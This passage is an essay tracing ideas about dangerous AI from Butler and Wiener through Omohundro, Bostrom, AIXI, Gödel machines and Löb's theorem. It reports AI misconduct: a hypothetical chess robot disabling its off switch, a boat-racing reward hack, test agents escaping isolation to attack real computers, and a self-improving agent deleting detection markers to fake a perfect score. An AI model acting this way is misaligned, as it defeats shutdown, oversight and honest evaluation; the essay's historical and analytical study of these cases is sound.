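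Butler got the idea from Darwin. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he obtained *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he reached New Zealand, and in late 1862 he published a dialogue about it in the same newspaper. His letter on machines followed about six months later. It uses Darwin's theory as well as his name, because it argues that simple things can become very capable without anybody planning the result. Darwin and Butler therefore meet both conditions for direct lineage, unlike Gödel and Turing.

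Butler recalled in the preface to a later edition of *Erewhon* that he rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865 and then enlarged it again for the novel. The Erewhonians have destroyed most of their machines because a learned treatise persuaded them to. *The Book of the Machines*, the part of the novel that Turing cited, presents that treatise. It argues that the Earth was once a hot, lifeless ball, and an observer would have thought it impossible for consciousness to appear there. Machines have little consciousness today, as molluscs do, but that is no guarantee that they won't have more later. The book warns of the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing, rather than of any existing machine, and urges people to check them while they still can. It also questions whether it will ever be safe to trust a machine's moral sense.

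Butler said he did not mean any of this. In a letter to Darwin, which the Darwin Correspondence Project publishes as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He put it into the novel to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with the natural world. Soon afterwards Samuel Butler told Darwin that a new preface would make clear he had "intended no villainy by the machines". He had a reason to play the theory down, since some critics thought he was mocking Darwin, whom he admired. Still, people who found the parody's reasoning convincing seem to have used it as a serious source.

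### Čapek's robots

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. His brother Josef suggested the word, from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers. The robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal, and their designer has left out everything a worker does not need, such as feelings. The manager hopes they will free people from work, the shareholders want dividends, and governments buy robots as soldiers. Then one of the company's scientists secretly makes some of them more human. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

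Čapek wrote the play three years after the Russian Revolution, and its plot is a workers' uprising. But when the directors ask who is to blame, the company's commercial manager gives an answer that sounds more recent. He blames customer demand, saying that nobody could have stopped making robots while everyone wanted to buy them.

### Wiener

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener is a better candidate for the popular story, because he trained as a logician and could have carried ideas from the foundations of mathematics into the fear of machines. His 1913 Harvard doctorate compared the treatment of relations in *Principia Mathematica* with an older system. He then studied under Russell in Cambridge and attended Hilbert's lectures in Göttingen. In 1914 he found a way to define an ordered pair using only sets, which simplified Russell's logic.

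His warnings grew out of different work, which he did during the Second World War. An anti-aircraft shell takes many seconds to reach its target, so the gunner has to aim where the aeroplane will be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who later built von Neumann's computer, looked for a statistical way to predict this. The work led them to think about feedback, in which a device measures the gap between what it has done and what it is meant to do, and acts to reduce it. A thermostat does this when it turns on the heating in a cold room. In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth proposed that purposeful behaviour in general works this way, which meant that a machine could pursue a goal.

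Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, worried mostly about what people would do with such machines. In the first edition he said that one of his purposes was to warn "against the dangers of a purely selfish exploitation of these possibilities". He protested against organisations in which orders only travel down from the top, which he said was the ideal of fascists and of strong men in business and government. But he also compared decision-making machines to the spirits in fairy tales, and advised that a djinnee found in a bottle "had better be left there". He warned that a machine that cannot learn will carry out its orders literally, and that one that can learn will not necessarily decide as we would.

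Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) focused on the machines themselves. He attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, which he said people had used to dismiss Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. His counterexample was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It scored each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each multiplied by a weight. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weights would best have separated its past wins from its losses. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

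Losing at checkers is harmless, so Wiener needed two further points to argue that machines could be dangerous. One was that machines can act faster than we can follow. We may be able to understand everything a machine does, but only after it has finished, just as a driver whose senses worked too slowly would hit a wall before he braked. Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles are sound but he cannot sense their position, so he falls over. Similarly, an off switch is useless to someone who learns too late that he should press it.

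Wiener's other point was about goals. Nobody can train a machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use a war game. Wiener warned that if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. If the game awards ten points for each enemy city destroyed and deducts five for each of the country's own, a plan that destroys twelve cities on each side scores 60 and counts as a victory. In Wiener's peaceful example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Something similar happens in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son.

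Wiener concluded that if we use a machine we cannot interrupt, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" (quoted in Orange Pill Wiki's *Norbert Wiener*). He returned to the theme in his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). There he observes that fighting evil is fairly easy when friends and enemies stand in two clear lines, and asks what happens when they do not and we must leave the decision to something else (passage reproduced in The Marginalian, 2019). I. J. Good had raised the same worry about machines' aims about a year before Wiener's 1960 paper.

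Logic does appear in the 1960 paper. Wiener says that a chess player thinks on several levels, such as tactics, strategy, and how much of the past is relevant to choosing a strategy. He compares these levels with Russell's theory of types, which avoids paradoxes by separating classes from classes of classes. Just as questions about all types at once lead to paradox, he says, a search for the best policy on all levels at once leads to confusion. This is only an analogy, since Wiener claims that the levels correspond to Russell's types "in a certain way", and his example of the bankrupt bottle factory does not depend on it.

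Afflictor's *If We Can Do Anything In A Clear And Intelligible Way* reprints part of an article Wiener wrote for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the paper did not print at the time. Wiener claimed there that machines can take over any task people know how to do clearly and intelligibly. This earlier remark is closer to Turing, since it loosely resembles the Church–Turing thesis. Wiener knew and admired Turing's work, and logic probably helped to convince him, as it had convinced Turing, that machines could do much of what people call thinking. But his warning about purposes came from feedback, a checkers program and some frightening stories.

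### Goals that nobody intended

Wiener's examples involve badly stated goals. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked what a sufficiently capable machine would do given almost any goal. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that, without special precautions, it will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

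His argument uses expected utility, a standard measure in economics. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose the chess robot counts each win as 1. If it leaves its off switch alone, it has a 60% chance of staying on tomorrow and winning 100 games, so the expected value is 60. If it spends part of the day disabling the switch, it has time for only 95 wins, but the chance of staying on rises to 99%, and the expected value is about 94. The robot therefore disables the switch, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

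The conclusion follows only if the robot understands its switch, can disable it, and values nothing except chess. The robot must also consistently maximize expected utility, which real programs may not do. Wiener made a similar complaint in 1960, when he said that von Neumann's theory of games did not describe the machines that actually played games. Omohundro thought that a machine able to improve itself would tend to become consistent, because inconsistency would make it lose resources. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps he will have the item he started with and three pence less.

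Daniel Bernoulli used expected utility in 1738. Its modern foundation comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the second edition they proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility. Von Neumann had learned to work from axioms in Hilbert's circle, so this may be Hilbert's best claim to have influenced the premise about ends, and it reaches AI through economics. But von Neumann and Morgenstern did not need incompleteness or computability for their proof. (One of their axioms is called "completeness", but it means only that a person can compare any two options.)

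Nick Bostrom supplied the other half of the argument in 2012 and repeated it in *Superintelligence*. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligent machine could therefore have making paperclips as its final goal. Following Omohundro, Bostrom added that machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, including survival and acquiring resources.

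The thesis resembles the view of David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Hume thought that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. Bostrom draws support from this but says he needs only the weaker claim that some agents could have desires strong enough to override whatever their beliefs might otherwise lead them to do. Followers of Kant would object that a fully rational being must recognise moral duties, but Bostrom avoids this objection by defining "intelligence" in a way that leaves out that kind of reason. The thesis is only that such a machine is possible. Showing that people are likely to build one also requires Wiener's point about how easily we ask for the wrong thing.

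Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical overview of speculation about AI, objects that a program designed for one goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. That is true, but Bostrom argues that the machine would seek power as a means, not as its ultimate purpose, just as Omohundro's robot disables its off switch so that it can play chess. Grba's stronger objection is that Bostrom's scenario assumes engineers can reproduce human intelligence in a computer, and nobody knows whether they can.

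### Bombs, transhumanists and a new field of study

Arguments about extinction were easier to take seriously after 1945. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first printed its Doomsday Clock, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning that nuclear war might put an end to the human race. Russell had also worked on the foundations of mathematics, but the paradox he found in set theory had nothing to do with his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, which was based on what he had read about the bomb's effects.

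The people who later applied this kind of thinking to AI had mostly begun as enthusiasts. In the 1990s Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson discussed transhumanism, the use of technology to extend human life and improve human abilities, on a mailing list run by a Californian group called the Extropians. Someone posted Butler's *The Book of the Machines* there, apparently in August 1999. When Yudkowsky co-founded his institute in 2000, he wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he realised that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be good, and he came to see superintelligence as a danger.

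Bostrom's essay "Existential Risks" (2002) named the subject and defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He listed AI alongside nuclear war and engineered diseases. Oxford opened his Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and closed it in 2024, and Cambridge founded a similar centre in 2012. Much of the funding came from people who had made fortunes in technology. By Grba's count, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, granted about $413 million for research on AI risks between 2012 and 2024.

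Existential risk studies also attracted effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many of them had first focused on malaria and poverty. Some became longtermists, who hold that so many people might live in the future that protecting them matters more than almost anything else. This helps explain why so many people took up AI risk in the 2010s, but Wiener was already worried in 1960, before any of these groups existed.

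### The critics' family tree

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced these worries to a very different source, seven movements they group under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a technological singularity, cosmists want to spread intelligence through space, and the rationalists meant here are the online community that formed around Yudkowsky. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe this account as a normative map of where talk of existential risk came from.

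Gebru and Torres argue that the ambition to build a machine with general intelligence descends from early twentieth-century eugenics. They point to people who link the two, such as the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the Eugenics Society a few years later. They also point to shared ideas, above all the ranking of people by intelligence and the hope of replacing humanity with something better. On their account, people who long for superintelligence and people who dread it belong to the same tradition, and both draw attention away from the harm AI already does to workers and minorities. Grba adds that in 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' list a racist email about race and intelligence. Bostrom repudiated it in 2023, but Grba considers his apology inadequate.

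Grba argues that companies also gain financially from calling AI dangerous, because they can then claim that only large, careful firms like themselves should get a licence to build it.

Some of the people the TESCREAL account describes have disputed it. In 2023 Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, called it a conspiracy theory. They pointed out that transhumanist ideas also have roots on the left, among British socialist scientists such as J. D. Bernal. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the effective altruist and rationalist communities, objected in 2024 that the acronym lumps together groups that disagree about a great deal, including whether to build superintelligence at all.

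The critics have good evidence that ideas passed between these groups, since the same people belonged to several of them and read and funded each other. The claim of descent from eugenics is weaker. Wanting to improve human abilities does not imply wanting to control who has children, and worrying that a machine might pursue the wrong goal implies neither. Even proof of where the worry came from would not settle whether it is justified, since a person with bad motives or bad company can still be right about a danger. Likewise, if the popular story were true and the fear of AI did descend from Gödel, that would not make the fear any more rigorous.

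Bareis and colleagues also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable proportion of the papers linked the loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or a similar inner state. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but it does not apply to Wiener's bottle factory or Omohundro's chess robot, which would cause the same trouble without being aware of anything.

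Gödel is missing from nearly all of these accounts. Grba traces the idea of runaway AI to von Neumann and Good, and the belief that the mind is a computer to Turing, without naming Gödel, and mentions the limits of computation only to accuse the futurists of ignoring them. Gebru and Torres start their account with eugenics. Omohundro and Bostrom, who share the worries, base their arguments about AI's goals on expected utility. Turing appears more often than Gödel, but usually for his 1950 article. Bareis and colleagues found that its imitation game remains a popular point of reference, and they blame it for encouraging people to see humans and machines as rivals.

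### What people point to now

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. According to Bareis and colleagues, its open letter warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The Center for AI Safety then gathered signatures for a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Both appeals were mainly about systems that did not yet exist.

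Experiments had already provided some evidence, including a small and harmless version of Wiener's war game. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

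The most discussed case of the summer of 2026 was harmful. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the real computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

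The incident is strong evidence that capable systems can go beyond the limits their makers set, and that many of them can cooperate in doing so before anyone steps in. It is weaker evidence that machines will want to rule, because the agents were taking a hacking test and apparently went outside it to score well.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei wrote that AI systems were starting to improve AI "across the industry". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators might help with the difficulty Wiener illustrated with ataxia, because people must know what a machine is doing to stop it in time. There is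 more disagreement about whether the whole industry should slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, according to ETV Bharat, implied that it did not need to, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

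## How did this mathematics enter AI safety research?

Wiener, Omohundro and Bostrom could explain their worries about machines without using a theorem of Gödel's or Turing's. But from about 2000, some of the people who took the danger seriously were also working with the mathematics of proof and computation. Part of this mathematics came from Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American who attended the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched AI as a field. In 1960 he circulated a general theory of how to predict the next item in any series of observations.

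### Prediction with every possible program

Suppose you have seen the digits 010101 and want to know the next one. Solomonoff's answer is to consider every program that a universal machine can run and keep those whose output begins with 010101. Short programs count for more than long ones, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Schmidhuber (2010), in *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous*, gives the formula for the weight M of any string of digits x:

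M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Suppose a 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and the shortest program that prints 0101011 has 16 bits. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/65,536. If no other program mattered, the odds would be 64 to 1 that the next digit after 010101 is 0. This weighting is an exact version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

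The theory depends on Turing's universal machine. Because the machine can run every program, the sum includes every pattern a computer could produce. The choice of universal machine doesn't matter much, since any one can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length.

The German researcher Marcus Hutter later proved how well the method works, assuming that the observations follow probabilities a computer could calculate. If a predictor that knows those probabilities makes 10,000 errors because the data are partly random, Solomonoff's method will make more, but the excess will only be on the order of the square root of 10,000, which is 100.

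Nobody can run it. Some programs print 0101, then calculate for a very long time, and may or may not print anything else. Deciding whether to count them would require solving a version of the halting problem. Turing's work therefore supplied both the theory's main tool and the reason people can only approximate it.

In 1985 Solomonoff described an "infinity point" at which machine researchers would improve without limit in a finite time. He worked this out from how quickly computers were getting cheaper, without using his theory of prediction.

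### AIXI and Shane Legg

In 2000 Hutter turned Solomonoff's theory of prediction into a theory of action, which he called AIXI. An AIXI agent receives observations and rewards from its surroundings. It considers every sequence of actions it could take up to some time limit, uses Solomonoff's method to predict the rewards that would follow, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted total reward. It then repeats the process, taking into account the new observation and reward. Schmidhuber calls AIXI a yardstick for any practical approach to general AI, but AIXI, like Solomonoff's method, cannot be computed.

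AIXI gave people worried about AI an exact example. It would be better than any human at getting rewards, which would be its only goal. If a person gave the rewards by pressing a button, AIXI might get the most reward by taking the button from that person. But this is the same kind of argument as Omohundro's about the chess robot, and it applies to any sufficiently capable machine that maximises a reward.

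Shane Legg wrote a master's thesis on Solomonoff's theory in the 1990s. Around 2000 he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted machines as intelligent as people by about 2029. Legg later said that the book had convinced him. He then wrote a doctoral thesis under Hutter, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which ends with a discussion of the dangers of superintelligent machines. He and Hutter also proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by adding up its expected rewards in every computable environment, giving simple environments more weight.

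In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. It became one of the leading AI companies, and Google bought it in 2014. In a written interview in 2011, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of this century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

Legg is probably the best example of someone who went from Turing's mathematics to alarm about AI. He knew the theory before he began to worry, and he used it to define a superintelligent machine. But he became convinced that such a machine was coming because of Kurzweil's curve of computing power, which doesn't depend on any proof about the halting problem.

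### The Gödel machine

Hutter worked in Switzerland at the same laboratory as Jürgen Schmidhuber, who dates the beginning of AI to Gödel's 1931 paper. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving program in a report called *Gödel Machines*. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, explains how it works:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, such as controlling a robot, and a second program that searches for proofs.
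2. It also has a list of axioms. They describe its hardware, its own software, whatever its makers know about its surroundings, and a measure of success. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input reads 11.
3. The search program tries out possible rewrites of the software, together with possible proofs. It stops when it has a proof that making a certain rewrite now will lead to more reward than leaving the software alone.
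4. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the search program.

The proof must also show that rewriting the software now is better than leaving it alone and searching for a better rewrite, so Schmidhuber calls every rewrite "globally optimal". The link with Gödel is self-reference. Gödel used arithmetic to describe formulas, which let him build a sentence about its own provability. Schmidhuber describes a program in the program's own axioms, which lets it prove things about itself.

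In his lecture for Serious Science, Schmidhuber says that Gödel machines formalise I. J. Good's remarks about an intelligence explosion "in a certain sense". They formalise self-improvement, but Good also claimed that the improvements would come quickly and make machines far more intelligent than people. The design doesn't imply this, because a Gödel machine might search for a million years without finding a useful proof.

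It also has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove is one. Schmidhuber traces this limit to incompleteness and says it should not worry us, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". Engineers, however, routinely adopt changes because they did well in tests. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that every machine that waits for proof misses infinitely many improvements. A computer can list everything that a proof system proves, but it cannot list all the real improvements. Some are improvements only because the old program would have run for ever, and there is no general way to establish that.

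A Gödel machine is safe only by the measure of success its makers give it. If they chose the wrong measure, as Wiener feared, the machine would still prove that each rewrite was an improvement by that measure.

### Testing instead of proof

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself in any useful way. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement to prove that each change is an improvement. They point out that even an obvious improvement, such as giving a program an extra tool, may confuse it in practice. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

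The system begins with one coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It prefers agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any of them. The parent reads the records of its own test results, decides what to add to its code, and writes the new version. The system tests this new agent on 10 programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive and tests it on 50 more. It gives the best agents a test of 200 tasks.

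After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python projects, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and have another model choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts missing. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. Scores on SWE-bench fell twice, in rounds 4 and 56, along the line of agents that led to the best one. A system that always built on its current best agent would have abandoned that line.

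The improvements still helped when the researchers replaced the language model with a newer one. The original agent then solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

This is real self-improvement, though still a long way from an intelligence explosion. The language model and the procedure for choosing parents never changed. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Later projects have gone further. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a "Huxley-Gödel Machine" that evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform as a group.

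A system that relies on tests can use improvements that nobody could prove, but it gives up the guarantee that a proof would give. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, reported a side experiment in which agents were supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

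Things can go wrong even if no agent cheats. Moser and colleagues imagine a test with a time limit. Suppose a program can do six tasks, but all of them too slowly, so that it scores 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another:

| Updates | Tasks it can do | Score on the timed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every update passes the test, and the program ends up half as capable as it was. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit.

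The agents in these newer systems do not prove anything about themselves, so "Gödel" in their names refers to Schmidhuber's design. They resemble Gödel's own work mainly in that a program acts on a description of itself.

### Löb's theorem

The closest connection between Gödel and AI safety is Löb's theorem, from 1955. Gödel had studied a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable". *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025) recounts that in 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is provable" is in fact provable. Martin Löb, a German-born logician working in England, showed that it is, and that it is therefore true.

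His theorem is more general than that. Let S be a formal system strong enough for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and let P be any statement. Suppose S proves the statement "if S proves P, then P is true". Then S also proves P.

This is odd, because "if S proves P, then P is true" seems to be something that anyone who trusts S would accept for every P. The proof is short if one already has the second incompleteness theorem, which tells us that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

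1. Suppose that S proves "if S proves P, then P is true".
2. Add not-P to S as a new axiom. The enlarged system can now reason that, since P is false, S does not prove P.
3. Adding not-P leads to a contradiction only if S proves P. So the enlarged system has proved that it is itself consistent.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent.
5. So not-P leads to a contradiction in S, which means that S proves P.

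A consistent system can therefore say "if I prove this, it is true" only about statements that it proves anyway.

### A successor that an agent can trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff noticed that this causes trouble for a machine that tries to build a better version of itself. Yudkowsky announced their paper on it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They had refined it at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, with help from Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. "Tiling" refers to agents that approve building very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

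A program might control the gates of a dam and act only when its formal system S proves that the action is safe. Before handing control to a faster program that uses the same system and follows the same rule, it would have to prove that whatever the new program does will be safe.

The original program can't check the new program's actions one by one, because if it could predict them all, it would have little need for a successor. Its only guarantee is that the new program won't take an action unless S proves it safe. So it has to prove, for every possible action, "if S proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, S then proves that *every* action is safe, including opening all the gates at once. If the original program is to trust its successor's reasoning on every subject, S also proves that 0 = 1.

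A program with a consistent system therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

The program could approve a successor with a weaker system. Let S₀ be the usual axioms of arithmetic. Let S₁ be S₀ together with the assumption that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same assumption about S₁, and let S₃ add it about S₂. Suppose that the first program uses S₃:

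1. It can approve a successor that uses S₂.
2. That successor can approve one that uses S₁.
3. The next can approve one that uses S₀.

The program that uses S₀ cannot approve another like itself, so the series ends there or continues with systems weaker than ordinary arithmetic. Each new dam program may be faster than the one before, but it can prove less. In his 1938 thesis, Turing had built a similar series in the opposite direction, adding axioms to make each system stronger than the last.

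There are ways around the obstacle. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own paper gives two ways to construct an endless series of agents that can justify each other without dropping below a given strength. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the usual logics of knowledge and belief run into Löb's theorem if an agent uses them to reason about itself, and proposes two that don't. A forum post, *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, suggests that an agent can believe, from outside its logic, that the logic is sound. A reader replied that adding this belief creates a larger system, which can prove the old one sound but still can't prove itself sound. The reply seems right, and Lucas ran into the same difficulty with his additional axioms.

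Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose the players are two copies of a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will. Löb's theorem implies that both copies cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let P be the statement "both copies cooperate". If P is provable, each copy will find a proof and cooperate, so P is true. The proof system the copies use can itself prove that if P is provable, then P is true, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. Real programs cannot search for proofs without limit, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources.

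These arguments require mathematical logic, unlike Good's or Wiener's. Stating the Löbian obstacle takes the idea of a formal system, and the proof above relies on Gödel's second theorem.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questioned how much the Löbian obstacle matters. It argued that AI had recently succeeded because researchers had moved from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof's conclusions about the real world are no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because they depend on assumptions about probability. Developments since then support the objection. AI companies train and test a new model before they release it, but they don't prove that it is safe, so the Löbian obstacle has never stopped them. The results about cheating and time limits show why somebody might still want a proof.

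### Probabilities for mathematical statements

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute published "Logical Induction", a theory of how a machine can assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proved or disproved them. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if the proof would take a thousand years to find.

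Their method works like a market. Each mathematical statement has a contract that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the contract's price is the machine's probability for the statement. Suppose the machine gives a probability of one half to "the billionth digit of π is 7", and to every similar statement about later digits. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s. A trader could therefore sell all these contracts at 50 cents, pay out $1 on about one in ten, and make an average profit of about 40 cents on each. Garrabrant and colleagues required that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They then described a program that sets its prices to meet this requirement.

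Such a program learns to give each possible value of a digit of π a probability of about 10% long before it can calculate the digit. It also learns to rely on its own later probabilities. Roughly, if it is confident that it will one day give a statement a high probability, it gives the statement a high probability now. It also becomes confident that its axioms will not produce a contradiction in proofs of any length it can specify, though it still can't *prove* that they are consistent.

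A machine of this kind can be confident in its own reasoning, which Löb's theorem rules out for a machine that requires proof. The obstacle remains for the dam program, which was supposed to act only on proofs. This kind of machine is also much too slow to use, and it assigns probabilities but does not make decisions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the institute's research, cites Garrabrant's 2017 post "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory".

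### *Gödel, Escher, Bach*

Many people who later worked on AI first read about Gödel in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize. Hofstadter explains the incompleteness theorem through dialogues, puzzles, and comparisons with Bach's music and M. C. Escher's drawings, and he also discusses Henkin's sentence. He argues that a self arises when a system contains a description of itself, as arithmetic does in Gödel's proof, and he calls this a "strange loop". He rejected Lucas's argument and thought machines would be able to think one day, although he expected it to take a very long time.

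On an early personal web page, Yudkowsky praised the book above every other he had read. The book probably helps explain why he saw a self-improving AI as a problem about self-reference, where an engineer might have seen a problem about testing. But it isn't a warning about machines, and Yudkowsky has said that Vinge started him thinking about superintelligence.

Hofstadter, the best-known popular writer on Gödel, became alarmed about AI much later. In a podcast interview in the summer of 2023 he said that its progress had shaken his most basic beliefs, that he thought about it every day, and that he feared humanity would soon be eclipsed. He mentioned the programs that had beaten the best players at chess and Go, better machine translation, and language models such as GPT-4. In 1979 he had guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might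 sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. He had also expected deep thought to require loops, a feature he had taken from Gödel, and he became afraid because machines succeeded without them. He was surprised that networks in which signals travel in only one direction could produce what looked like deep thought.

### Which came first?

The order of events suggests that logic did not lead Yudkowsky's institute to its worries. Yudkowsky already saw superintelligence as a danger by 2004, when he published a proposal for the goals a superintelligent machine should have. The proposal does not depend on Löb's theorem. He wrote an illustrated introduction to the theorem in 2008, and the workshop on tiling agents took place in 2012.

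The people involved described the order of events in much the same way. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, met three sceptics to discuss its plans: Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic; Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the foundation Open Philanthropy; and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser says that the institute had spent most of its history on strategy, building a community and teaching people to think more rationally. He had turned to technical research only at the beginning of 2013. He thought that nobody else would do it, that it would attract more brilliant people than strategy did, and that universities would take it more seriously.

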